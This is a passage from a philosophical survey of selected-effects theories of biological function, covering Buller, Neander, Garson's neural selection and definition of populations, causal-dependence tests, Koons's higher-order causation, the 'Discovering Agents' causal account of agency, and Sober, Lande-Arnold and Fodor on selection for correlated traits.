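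But the weak theory may count too many effects as functions. The biologist George Williams discussed flying fish, which leap out of the water, presumably to escape predators, and would die if they stayed in the air. A flying fish's weight brings it back down and so contributes to its survival. Williams thought it absurd to suppose the fish needs an adaptation for falling. Buller replies that having weight is not hereditary in the relevant sense, because no gene could make a fish weightless. A *particular* weight is hereditary, and it could have a function if it affected how long the fish glides.

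This reply reintroduces variation, since a functional trait no longer needs actual rivals but must be the sort of trait that could have had them. The weak theory does not require selection for the particular trait, but it still depends on selection, because Buller applies it only to systems that have fitness, and these are the systems that undergo natural selection.

### Why this zebra has stripes

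Buller also argues that selection does not help explain why an individual has a trait. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, illustrated the point with a classroom that admits only children who can read. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can. That child may have learned at home, and could read with or without the rule. Similarly, selection explains why most zebras have stripes, but a particular zebra has them because of the genes it inherited and how it developed.

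Neander disagreed, and Buller sets out her argument with an example. Organisms with one parent each start with the genes *a*, *b* and *c* at three places. Mutations change these to *A*, *B* and *C* one at a time, and selection spreads each new combination through the population before the next mutation happens. Only the full combination *ABC* produces a certain trait. *ABC* needs just one mutation to first appear, because selection has already made *ABc* universal. If only *Abc* were available, two mutations would have to happen at once. If each mutation has a one-in-a-million chance, selection raises the chance of getting *ABC* in a single birth from one in a trillion to one in a million. Neander concludes that selection helped to cause the combination, and so helped to cause the trait in every organism that later inherited it.

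Buller replies that selection made *ABC* more likely to appear somewhere in the population, but no more likely to appear in one organism than in another. But selection could still be a cause of one organism's having *ABC*, just as a factory that pollutes a town's water may raise everyone's risk equally and still be a cause of one resident's illness. A better reply appeals to the organism's parentage. If selection had gone differently, other organisms might have existed instead, but it isn't clear that *this* one could have existed without the genes it got from its parent.

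Garson sides with Sober but doesn't think much depends on the matter. When biologists say that stripes are for deterring flies, they want to explain why zebras in general have stripes, not why one zebra, Amadi, does. Buller finds this paradoxical, because etiological theories define the function of *this* heart or *these* stripes but would explain something about a population. The mismatch is probably harmless, since Amadi's stripes can have their function because they belong to a type, and selection can explain why that type is common.

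In a related objection, García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that selection passively filters traits that already work, so organisms must first do the physical work of producing those traits, surviving and reproducing. They conclude that selected-effects theories lead to a vicious regress, in which each function depends on earlier traits that already functioned.

They are right that a trait has to do something useful before selection can favour it. But the regress stops if the first instance of the trait had the effect without having it as a function. Buller describes a male whose mutation gives him "killer" sperm, which attack the sperm of other males. They help him enormously, but he has them by luck. His sons have them because the killing helped their father, so in the sons the killing is a function. Odd as it may seem, the father's and sons' sperm can be identical and still differ in function,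 since only the sons have such sperm because of what such sperm did.

### Synapses and habits

Part of the human visual system specialises in recognising written words, and other areas of the brain can become involved in playing Tetris. Natural selection can't have favoured brain structures for either task. On Neander's definition, then, much of what neuroscientists study would have no function of its own.

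Garson thinks the brain acquires new functions during life through *neural selection*, in which some connections outlast others because of what they do. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre. These connections, called synapses, compete for the fibre, and two weeks later only one remains.

Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found evidence of a similar competition in kittens in the 1960s. Normally, most neurons in a kitten's visual cortex respond to both eyes. When the researchers deprived one eye of sight for the first few months of life, most of the neurons responded only to the other eye, even after the deprived eye could see again. When they deprived both eyes, the neurons did not lose their connections to either one in this way. Disuse alone therefore couldn't explain the loss, and the active connections from the good eye must have driven out the others.

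Synapses don't make copies of themselves, so on Millikan's theory the surviving synapses have no direct functions. On Garson's generalized selected-effects theory, a function is an activity that caused a trait's differential reproduction *or its differential retention* in a population. Synapses from the good eye outlasted competing synapses because they carried visual information, so that is their function.

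The theory also applies to learning by trial and error. A rat may run, jump or pull a lever. If pulling the lever brings food, the rat does it more often and does the other things less. Millikan counts each pull as a copy of earlier pulls, so that the behaviour can have a direct function. Garson finds it more natural to say that the rat had several dispositions and kept one of them. On his theory, keeping the disposition in this way is enough to make getting food one of its functions.

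His main argument is that anyone who accepts the selected-effects theory already has reason to accept his version. Philosophers accept the selected-effects theory because it separates functions from accidents, allows for malfunction and explains why a thing is there. Differential retention does all of this for a synapse, so requiring copying as well is arbitrary if copying adds nothing to these explanations.

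Not every change in the brain gives something a function, however. According to Hebb's rule, when one neuron frequently activates another, their connection grows stronger. Garson holds that this process alone creates no new functions, because no connection wins at another's expense. (Gradient descent raises a similar question, since it adjusts all of a network's weights together.)

Brandon Conley thinks Millikan's derived functions make Garson's new theory unnecessary. Natural selection favoured brains that could adapt their connections to circumstances. A particular synapse can therefore derive its function from the mechanism that retained it, just as the cuttlefish's pattern derives its function from the mechanism that produced it. Roloff also defends this part of Millikan's theory in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. Garson concedes that synapses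 can have functions on this account, but finds it needlessly roundabout.

Garson's theory implies that one structure can have conflicting functions. The brain's reward system evolved to make animals pursue things like food and sex. In someone addicted to cocaine, learning may have given the same system the function of pursuing cocaine at the expense of food and sex. Harriet Fagerberg, another critic, counts such conflicts against the theory. Garson replies that they are interesting rather than a problem for the theory, and that the older theory has them too. Among water striders, for example, selection between individuals may favour sexually aggressive males while selection between groups works against them.

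### Rocks that outlast other rocks

The usual objection to Garson's theory concerns rocks on a beach. Waves wear away the softer rocks until only the hard ones remain. The hard rocks have lasted longer because they resist erosion, but this isn't their function, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned.

Garson's first reply was that selection happens only in a *population*, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. A rock on a beach erodes at the same rate whatever happens to the others. The same reply deals with the leaks, if each laboratory has its own staff. But Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile rub together and the harder ones help wear away the softer ones, so these rocks do affect one another's chances of lasting.

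To exclude the pile, Garson borrowed a measure called *linkage* from John Matthewson, a philosopher of biology. Linkage is the number of pairs of members that affect each other divided by the number of possible pairs. Ten rocks stacked in a triangle, with four in the bottom row, have 18 touching pairs out of a possible 45, so their linkage is 0.4. Synapses competing for one muscle fibre have a linkage close to 1, because if one succeeds, the others fail. If a population needed a linkage above, say, 0.5, the pile would not count as a population.

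This excludes only some piles. Three rocks that all touch one another have a linkage of 1. Conley suggested putting rocks in a tumbler, where over time each would strike many of the others, and Peter Schulte gave the similar example of a rockfall. Garson now accepts that linkage can't solve the problem.

Linkage also comes in degrees, and Matthewson concluded that functions do too. He argued that selection varies in strength. It has favoured nostril hairs, which keep out dust, much less strongly than chloride channels in cell membranes. Failure of these channels causes cystic fibrosis. A selected-effects theorist could reply that any amount of selection is enough for a full function. That would give traits many unnoticed minor functions, but it wouldn't turn every useful effect into a function. Holding up glasses still wouldn't be a function of noses, because noses weren't selected for it.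 The reply is less helpful with linkage, where the question is whether there was a population for selection to act on at all.

Schulte himself suggested that members of a population must *compete*. When two mice run for the same piece of food, the faster one harms the slower by doing what benefits itself. But a hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one, and even wears away a little itself. Garson thinks this is nearly right, but that it also covers an animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it, which harms others in the course of helping itself without competing with them. In his 2024 definition, the members of a population are individuals of the same type that use common resources and, in doing so, affect one another's ability to use them. He includes cooperation as well as competition.

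The new definition excludes the rocks, since rocks in a tumbler don't use up anything that other rocks need. But it has trouble with a case from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who imagined two strains of bacteria growing at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other, and counted this as natural selection. If one strain grows faster because it has a better enzyme for digesting sugar, it would be strange for the enzyme to acquire its function only when the sugar begins to run short. Pierrick Bourrat used Lewontin's case to argue that Garson's choice of definition is arbitrary. Garson answers that his definition makes the boundaries of a population a matter of fact, whereas biologists who define a population by region can draw them wherever they like. That may be a good reason to define populations by interaction rather than region, but it doesn't explain why the enzyme should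 have no function until the sugar runs short.

The words "of the same type" also cause difficulties. Garson doesn't want whole squirrels to acquire functions when grey squirrels displace red squirrels by eating more of the acorns. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that this clause fails to exclude such cases, and that on one reading it is arbitrary. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, had already argued against extending the theory to things that do not reproduce.

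The new definition also doesn't clearly exclude all lifeless things. In a tub of ice cream left in the freezer for months, large ice crystals grow by taking up water that small ones lose, and the small ones shrink and disappear. The crystals are of the same type, they draw on the same water, and some outlast others because of how they take it up. By Garson's definition, taking up water seems to be a function of the crystals that remain. He could say that crystals don't really *use* water and that water isn't a *resource* for them. But if using a resource means more than taking something up and thereby lasting longer, it probably means taking up something one needs or benefits from. That would reintroduce Bedau's condition, which the theory was supposed to do without.

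Requiring copying again would exclude the ice crystals, but the synapse would also lose its direct function. Some lifeless things would still qualify, because the clay crystals Bedau described copy themselves.

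## Tests of causal dependence

Selected-effects theorists disagree about whether functions require copying, but they agree with Wright that a thing with a function is there because of something it does. Wright used "because" in its ordinary causal sense, which leaves some choice about what the claim requires. If X is the thing and Z is the effect, the claim that X is there because it does Z could mean that X passes any of these tests:

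1. *Absence test*: if X had not done Z, X would not be there.
2. *Comparison test*: among variants that differ only in whether they do Z, the ones that do it are more likely to be there.
3. *History test*: an actual chain of causes runs from earlier occurrences of Z to X's being there now.
4. *Response test*: if Z had led to something different, the process that produces X would have produced something different.

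Pumping blood passes all of these tests. Without it, animals would not have hearts. Animals whose hearts pump badly tend to die out. Earlier pumping kept animals alive, and their descendants inherited hearts. If moving blood had stopped helping animals, perhaps because oxygen reached their tissues in some other way, selection would no longer have preserved hearts that pumped well.

The belt buckle that stops a bullet fails all of them. It was on the belt before the bullet arrived, and the factory would have made the same buckle whatever bullets did on hitting it. (The next morning is more awkward. The soldier is still alive and still wearing the buckle partly because it stopped the bullet, so the absence and history tests now wrongly suggest a function.)

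Boorse's leaking hose passes the absence test, because the scientist would have mended a harmless leak. It also passes the history test, because the break is still there an hour later as a result of the gas that escaped in the first minute. It passes the comparison test too, if the rival can be an imaginary leak of air. Yet the leak has no function, so a thing's presence can depend on an effect without that effect being its function. The leak seems to fail only the response test, because if worn rubber caused the break, the rubber would have split in the same place whatever the gas did afterwards.

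### A thing that would have been there anyway

The absence test can also be too strict. A hypothetical beetle lives on a poisonous shrub and has an enzyme that breaks down the poison. Larvae with a faulty enzyme die on the leaves, so the beetles have the enzyme because it breaks down the poison. The enzyme is also orange and turns the whole beetle orange, but birds never see the beetles in the dense shrub, and their colour has made no difference to them.

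The beetles' ancestors ate grass until a drought killed it, and then they moved to the shrub. If the enzyme had not broken down the poison, they would have moved to the orange lichen on nearby rocks. Birds hunt there and would have eaten the beetles that weren't orange. The enzyme would then have spread because of its colour, and beetles would still have it today.

So the enzyme would be there even if it didn't break down poison. But breaking down poison is surely its function, and it would be strange if that depended on what grows on nearby rocks. Philosophers of causation call this pattern *pre-emption*, where one cause produces the result but a backup would have produced it otherwise.

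| Effect | Absence test | Comparison test | History test | Response test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts pump blood | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A leak releases chlorine | Passes | Passes, against an imaginary rival | Passes | Seems to fail |
| A belt buckle stops a bullet | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| An enzyme breaks down poison | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes, if the beetles stay on the shrub |

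Describing the enzyme more precisely to save the absence test makes the test too easy to pass. Breaking down the poison would pass, because if the enzyme hadn't done so, there would have been no such enzyme in beetles *living on this shrub*. But being orange would pass too, because if the enzyme had not been orange, there would have been no *orange* enzyme in the beetles, and that doesn't make being orange its function.

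It is better to hold the surroundings fixed, as the comparison test does. If $b$ stands for everything else about the beetles and where they live, the test requires that

$$P(\text{enzyme remains} \mid \text{breaks down poison}, b) > P(\text{enzyme remains} \mid \text{does not}, b)$$

This is true on the shrub, and what would have happened on the lichen is irrelevant. The same restriction explains the qualification in the table's last column. If breaking down the poison had stopped helping and the beetles had moved to the lichen, they would still have ended up with the enzyme.

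The history test classifies the enzyme correctly without that restriction, but we need to be clear about what the causal chain is meant to explain. Robert Cummins, a causal-role theorist, denied that an organ's function could explain its presence. He argued that an animal has a heart because its genes specify one, and that nothing hearts do changes those genes. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, replies that what hearts do affects which genetic plans survive, though not which mutations occur.

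Cummins also mentioned a bowl-shaped hollow in a stone, which people use to hold holy water. A glacier made the hollow, so holding water seems to have nothing to do with why it is there. McClamrock answers that the glacier explains why the stone has a hollow, while the hollow's ability to hold water explains its place in the ritual. He compares the hollow to the screw that adjusts the idling speed of a car's engine. The screw's function explains why it is on the carburettor, but not how many threads it has per inch. So a thing's function can pass the history test as an explanation of its position or use, but fail it as an explanation of its shape.

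### Coins, buttons and feedback

In *Accidental Functions*, Ehring (1986) found a problem shared by many theories of function. On these theories, an effect of a part is one of its functions if the effect contributes to some result for the system containing the part. The theories differ on whether that result should be survival, reproduction, a goal or something good, but a part can contribute to any of these by accident.

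In Ehring's example, a silver dollar in Jones's shirt pocket deflects a bullet aimed at his chest. The coin contributes to Jones's goal of staying alive, but if he put it there for an unrelated reason, deflecting bullets is not its function. Ehring calls this the problem of "accidental G-generating effects", where G is the result a theory uses to identify functions. Changing G from contributing to a goal to survival or benefit doesn't solve the problem, because the coin also helps Jones survive and does him good.

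In *Function attributions and functional explanations*, Berent Enç (1979) tried to exclude accidents by changing what the effect has to explain. Wright required the effect to explain why the object is there, whereas Enç required it to explain why the object does what it does to produce the effect. For the heart to have the function of moving blood, for instance, the fact that contractions move blood must help explain why hearts contract. The coin fails this condition because the fact that hard, flat things stop bullets doesn't help explain why it stays hard and flat in Jones's pocket.

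Adams and Enç (1988), in *Not Quite By Accident*, explain how this condition separates functions from mere effects. On their account, a result is a mere effect if the object would continue its activity without it. This is the absence test applied to an activity instead of an object, and it fails in the same way when there is a backup. Suppose a heart's contractions would have continued even if they had not moved blood, because they helped to clear the lungs. Their function would still be to move blood.

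Ehring objected to Enç's condition with a different example, in which Jones would push a certain button whatever the result. The result then can't explain why Jones pushes it, but Ehring thinks there is still a function. His case is more radical than the heart's, since moving blood does explain why the heart contracts, even if something else would have explained it had moving blood not done so.

Enç also argued that if something has the function of producing an effect, it is normally the only kind of thing that can produce that effect in systems of that kind. This seems too strict. People cool down both by sweating and by sending more blood to the skin, and neither process loses its function because the other exists.

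On Frederick Adams's account, also published in 1979, an effect of a part is a function if it helps the system reach a goal, and it must do so through the system's feedback mechanism. A thermometer in a heating system helps keep a room warm in this way, because its reading controls the boiler and the boiler's heat changes the reading. The coin in Jones's pocket stops the bullet, but no feedback about bullets put it there or kept it there.

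For artefacts, the feedback Adams requires must carry information through whatever has the goal. Adams and Enç imagine that a complete heating system, with feedback circuits, popped into existence on Mars yesterday. They say that neither the system nor any of its parts has a function, though the system could acquire one if something with goals began to use it. So having circuits that keep a temperature steady isn't enough to give a system a function. The account also needs an independent way of telling which systems have goals, and Bedau's pendulums show how hard it is to find one.

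A heating system built by engineers and identical to the one on Mars would behave in exactly the same way, but it would have functions. This raises the question of what those functions explain. Enç and Adams (1992), in *Functions and Goal Directedness*, answer that functions have no causal mechanism of their own. They matter for how they classify the things we want to explain. If a wire comes loose in both systems, for example, the same physical event is a malfunction in the engineered system but only a change in the one on Mars.

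Adams and Enç deny functions to things that began by accident and whose effects are also sustained by accident. Ehring's theory allows functions even for things with wholly accidental origins. An accidental beginning can't rule out a function, since every useful mutation begins as an accident. But requiring that something non-accidental sustain the effect doesn't settle the matter either, because the chlorine reliably sustained the leak after it began by accident.

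### Causes that contain a causal connection

In *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, Koons returns to Wright's definition, which he also credits to the philosopher Charles Taylor, and tries to explain what its "because" means. A bird has wings because wings make flight possible. The cause is the fact that wings lead to flight, not a wing or a flight. Koons calls this *higher-order causation* because one causal connection is among the causes of something else.

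Millikan objected that a fact about what wings do now can't explain why wings are there now, so the definition has to mention what earlier wings did. Koons replies that the tendency of wings to produce flight is a timeless fact about how the world works, not a fact about the present, and that it helped cause ancestral birds to survive. In his account, the chain of causes still runs through those ancestors, but the connection between wings and flight is one of the causes.

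One way to make this precise uses probability. If $W$ stands for having wings and $F$ for flying, higher-order causation would require roughly that

$$P\big(W \mid P(F \mid W) > P(F \mid \neg W)\big) > P\big(W \mid P(F \mid W) \le P(F \mid \neg W)\big)$$

In words, wings are more likely to exist if they make flight more likely than if they don't. But wings do in fact make flight more likely, so the probability on the right-hand side is conditional on something that has no chance of being true. Christopher Hitchcock, a philosopher of causation, tried to avoid this problem by comparing many actual and hypothetical populations, where wings help with flight in some but not in others. Koons objects that we would then have to know which hypothetical populations to include and how much weight to give each one.

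Koons prefers to ask what the actual cause contained. He starts with the part of the world that caused the present bird to have wings, then considers smaller parts of it that leave out the connection between wings and flight. If none of these would have been enough to cause the wings, the connection was an indispensable part of the cause.

This handles the orange enzyme well. The enzyme actually spread because beetles ate poisonous leaves and it broke down the poison. Without the connection between the enzyme and the harmless leaves, the rest of that situation doesn't explain why the enzyme spread. The lichen and its birds don't matter, because they were not part of the actual cause. Koons covers such cases with a formula from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, which says that a cause can be a necessary part of a condition that was itself sufficient but not necessary. Breaking down poison was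 a necessary part of what actually preserved the enzyme, even though something else could have preserved it.

But Koons accepts that higher-order causation is not enough for a function. Ice can hold open a crack in a rock, and the open crack lets the ice stay. Fast water in a channel keeps out the silt that would slow it down. In each case, as with the leak, a thing is there because of what it does.

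He also discusses an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga that is harder to dismiss. A Nazi-like regime introduces a mutation into a minority. The mutation makes people nearly blind and makes seeing painful. The regime then kills members of the minority who lack it. After some generations the mutation is common because it damages sight, yet damaging sight doesn't seem to be its function. Unlike the ice, this case includes inheritance, variation and selection. A selected-effects theorist can exclude it with Godfrey-Smith's requirement that a trait help the larger system containing it, since the mutation only harms the people who carry it. Alternatively, the mutation may have a function, but only as an instrument of the regime.

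Koons's own solution requires *harmony*. A function harmonises with a system's other functions if performing it makes many of them more likely to succeed and does not make most of them significantly less likely to succeed. Pumping blood meets this condition because almost everything else in the body depends on it. The mutation does not, and neither does the ice, which belongs to no such system. Koons also requires the harmony to help explain why things of that kind exist, so a lucky combination of parts is not enough.

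The definition needs exceptions. After a massive injury, for instance, the body may slow its metabolism. It does this only when many other functions have already failed, so success at slowing metabolism is correlated with failure elsewhere. Koons therefore counts a function as harmonious if it helps others *given* that some have failed. Koons also wants the definition to cover artefacts, but a plain doorstop has only one function, so there are no others for that function to help. Read literally, the definition seems to imply that holding a door open is not a doorstop's function. Harmony may be a good sign that something is an organism, but it doesn't seem to be part of what it is to have a function.

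### Systems that would have adapted

A version of the response test appears in research on artificial intelligence. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an *agent*, meaning that it acts to achieve something, if different effects of its actions would lead it to change its *policy*, or rule for choosing actions. The paper is about agency rather than function, but it faces a similar problem with accidents. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider, so it does not pass the test.

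Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed identifying a system as an agent if assuming it has a goal allows a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this test considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. Their own definition requires experiments, or at least thought experiments, that change the consequences of an action.

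Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that $q$ is 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left.

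Kenton and colleagues describe the mouse with two sorts of variable. The *object-level* variables record what happens on one occasion: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism* variable, which specifies how that object-level variable depends on the others. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.

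The difference between changing a mechanism and changing an object-level variable matters most when the mouse plays many times. A change to a mechanism applies in every round, so the mouse can adapt to it, whereas a change to an object-level variable affects a single round after the mouse has finished learning. To find connections between mechanisms, an experimenter changes one, holds everything else fixed and checks whether another responds. If changing the mechanism that places the cheese changes the mouse's policy, the experimenter draws an arrow from that mechanism to the policy.

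Such an arrow doesn't by itself show that the mouse is after the cheese, because its policy also responds to the ice. Kenton and colleagues therefore mark some arrows as *terminal*. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's after the experimenter cuts W off from everything it directly affects.
- V's mechanism stops responding to W's after the experimenter cuts V off from everything it directly affects.

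To cut a variable off, the experimenter changes the mechanisms of the variables it affects so that they no longer respond to their usual inputs. The arrow from the cheese to the policy is terminal. Getting the cheese affects nothing further in the model, so it has no effects to cut off. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, the mouse would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved. The arrow from the ice is not terminal, because the mouse would ignore changes in the ice if its position made no difference to getting the cheese. The experimenter concludes that the mouse's choice is a decision and that the cheese is what the decision is for.

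The second condition also helps with the leak, which had seemed to fail the response test only because worn rubber caused the break. One could instead say that the process that keeps the break there includes the scientist, who would have mended it if the gas had been harmless. On that description, the leak responds to a change in what the gas does. But even if we cut the break off from its effect, so that the gas no longer affects the scientist, whether the break remains still depends on whether the scientist is awake, since a falling shelf could also knock the scientist out. The arrow therefore isn't terminal, and the leak is an accident on either description.

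If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat is not an agent on this definition because it doesn't adapt. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have made a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, since the combination does adapt.

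They reach the same conclusion about *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. If the effects of its actions change during training, training will produce a different policy. If they change after training ends, most such systems keep the policy they have. The training process therefore counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally doesn't. People count as agents partly because they can adapt when someone tells them that the consequences of their actions have changed, and a trained system that could use such information in the same way would presumably count too.

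The thermostat's inability to adapt doesn't matter for a theory of function, since hearts can't adapt either. An etiological theory is about what the process that produced a mechanism would have done, so a finished policy's failure to adapt doesn't show that its parts lack functions.

Kenton and colleagues also use their method to distinguish intended influence from side effects. For example, a system might learn to recommend articles that a model of the reader predicts will get clicks. Those articles may also change the reader's opinions. If the model learned from data about past readers, a change in how people's opinions respond to articles would change its predictions, and so the system's recommendations. Influencing opinions would then be more than a side effect. If the predictions didn't depend on how opinions change, the influence could be incidental, even if it was just as large.

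### Dividing a system into variables

The procedure starts from a list of variables already chosen. Ryan Carey raised this problem in a comment on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), a summary of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum. He agreed that the definition works well once the variables are sorted into object-level variables and mechanisms, but a physical system doesn't come with them sorted. Carey doubted that there are objectively right answers to questions such as whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, whether an ant fights because something in it represents a desire to save its queen, and how accurate that representation would have to be. He thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to provide a way of doing it.

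Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, accepted that the method relies on a division of variables, but replied that repetition often supplies a natural one. In a repeated game, what happens in each round is object-level, and whatever carries over and affects later rounds belongs to the mechanisms. Humans would have had a different reflex if they had evolved in a different world, so Everitt says that it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He distinguishes these cases from "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

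This answer works well for hearts and reflexes, since generations are a kind of repetition. It is less clear whether it works for someone who changes a policy halfway through a round after one surprising event, because the policy is then no longer fixed during the round. There are also many mechanisms that nobody can change directly. Everitt wasn't very worried about practical difficulties, because he thought the work's main value was in clarifying concepts.

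The choice of variables also affects what the procedure identifies as the goal. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself and the correctness of its readings. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. If the model leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. They regard both results as reasonable from different points of view. That may be acceptable for agents, but in a theory of function, what hearts are for should not change whenever a biologist leaves out a variable.

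Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals, but the proof assumes, among other things, that only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows pointing to them. Rocks on a beach seem to violate this assumption. Let one variable be the hardness of the rocks that remain and another be whether a rock wears away. If the waves destroyed hard rocks and spared soft ones, the remaining rocks would be soft. If hardness made no difference to wear, changing the rate of wear would not affect how hard the remaining rocks were. The arrow is therefore terminal, and the procedure would seem to classify the hardness of the remaining rocks as a decision. The hundred laboratories give the same result if the variable is the kind of gas that still leaks at the end of the day, even though the single leak did not. So the response test excludes a lone accident that keeps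 itself going, but it doesn't exclude sorting, and selected-effects theorists still need to say which kinds of sorting give things functions.

The procedure also doesn't identify which of a thing's effects is its function. If a thumping heart had attracted predators, selection would have favoured quieter hearts. The design of hearts would therefore respond to changes in what thumping leads to, as well as to changes in what pumping leads to. An experimenter who could change every mechanism would draw an arrow to the design of hearts from both. If the model also included survival, neither arrow would be terminal, and survival would be identified as the goal of both. To single out pumping, the experimenter has to hold the rest of the world as it actually was, with moving blood keeping animals alive and the noise making no difference.

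## Effects that always occur together

Hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping helped to preserve them. Sober introduced two terms for this situation in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). There is *selection for* a property if having it causes things to survive or reproduce. There is *selection of* the things that have that property, along with all their other properties. There was selection for pumping, and selection of hearts that pumped, thumped and were red.

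*From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes Sober's illustration, a child's toy with four levels, each with narrower holes than the one above. Balls of different sizes start at the top, and when a child shakes the toy, only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls are also the green ones. Shaking the toy therefore selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. The holes would let a small red ball through and stop a large green one, although the toy contains neither.

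Luque thinks the toy makes selection look too much like a filter. He imagines ten birds that arrive on an island with plenty of food. One pair can digest food twice as fast as the others, which leaves them more time to breed. Every bird survives and has young, so none is filtered out, but the fast digesters' genes still spread. He replaces the toy with a computer game in which each blue ball makes two copies of itself per generation and each red ball makes one. By the sixth generation there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones, and no ball has disappeared. All the balls are the same size, so there is selection for being blue and no selection for size. Sober's distinction therefore doesn't depend on anything being eliminated.

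### Direct and indirect selection

In real populations, traits usually go together only some of the time. In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method for working out which of several correlated traits selection has acted on. It rests on the relation

$$\mathbf{s} = \mathbf{P}\boldsymbol{\beta}$$

where:

- $\mathbf{s}$ lists the *selection differentials*. For each trait, this is the average after selection minus the average before it, within one generation.
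- $\mathbf{P}$ is a table of the variances of the traits and the covariances between them before selection.
- $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ lists the *selection gradients*. For each trait, this is how much an animal's fitness, relative to the population average, changes with that trait when the other measured traits stay the same.

Suppose that deep beaks help finches to crack seeds, and that the length of the beak makes no difference. Measure both traits in standard deviations, and let the correlation between them be 0.8. If the gradient for depth is 0.5 and the gradient for length is 0, then

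$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average beak becomes half a standard deviation deeper and 0.4 of a standard deviation longer, although no finch gained anything from a longer beak. These two shifts alone can't show that selection favoured only depth. But some finches have deep, short beaks and others have shallow, long ones, and comparing them shows that only depth matters. The calculation $\boldsymbol{\beta} = \mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{s}$ uses this information to recover gradients of 0.5 for depth and 0 for length.

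If the correlation is exactly 1, there are no such finches. Both traits then shift by 0.5, and the two equations reduce to one:

$$\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 0.5$$

Any pair of gradients with this sum fits the data. Selection might have favoured only depth, only length, or both equally. It might even have favoured depth with a gradient of 3 and worked against length with a gradient of −2.5. Correlations below 1 also cause difficulty. Estimating the gradients with the same precision takes $1/(1-r^2)$ times as many animals as it would if the traits were uncorrelated, which is almost three times as many at a correlation of 0.8 and about fifty times as many at 0.99.

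The gradients also depend on which traits the biologist measured. If large finches survive better and also happen to have deep beaks, a study that leaves out body size will find a positive gradient for beak depth. So a gradient is good evidence of selection for a trait, but a trait can have a positive gradient without being selected for.

### Fodor's argument

The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor thought that perfect correlation creates a problem that no amount of data could solve. He first raised it against *teleosemantics*, the view that what a mental state is about depends on functions, which its defenders usually take to be selected effects. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Assume for simplicity that in the frog's habitat the flies are exactly the things that are small, dark and moving. Philosophers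 call properties that belong to exactly the same things *coextensive*. If snapping at flies helped ancestral frogs, snapping at small, dark, moving things helped them just as much. The frog's detector could therefore be described as being for detecting flies or for detecting small, dark, moving things, and Fodor thought that nothing about selection favours either description.

Which description we choose determines what counts as a mistake. When the frog snaps at a pellet flicked past it, the snap is a mistake if the detector's function is to detect flies, but not if its function is to detect small, dark, moving things.

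Fodor later applied the argument to natural selection itself, first in *Against Darwinism* and then in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Claims about selection for a trait are *intensional*, which means that replacing a description with another that applies to the same things can make a true claim false. "There was selection for pumping" is true and "there was selection for thumping" is false, although the same hearts do both. Claims about beliefs are intensional too. Someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote novels without believing that Samuel Clemens did, because they think of the man under one name and not the other. A breeder can likewise select dogs for their coats and not for their ears, because the breeder has coats in mind. Natural selection has no mind to draw such distinctions, so Fodor concluded that it can't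 favour one of two traits that always occur together over the other. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, points out the scope of Fodor's claim, which is that natural selection can't explain why organisms have the traits they have.

The standard reply is that causes distinguish such effects, so no mind is necessary. Painting the small green balls red would not have stopped them from falling through the holes, but making them larger would have. Both statements are true even if nobody ever touches the toy, because they follow from how balls and holes interact. The same applies to the finches. When the correlation is 1, many pairs of gradients fit the data, but that doesn't make them all true. Someone could find out whether length mattered by filing the tips off some of the beaks, making them shorter but no shallower.

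Fodor agreed that one of two correlated traits can be the cause of success, and that an experiment can show which. For example, polar bears are white and also match their surroundings, but in an orange landscape they would be white without matching. He objected that biologists can't tell from the theory of natural selection alone which property mattered, so they have to find out in some other way.

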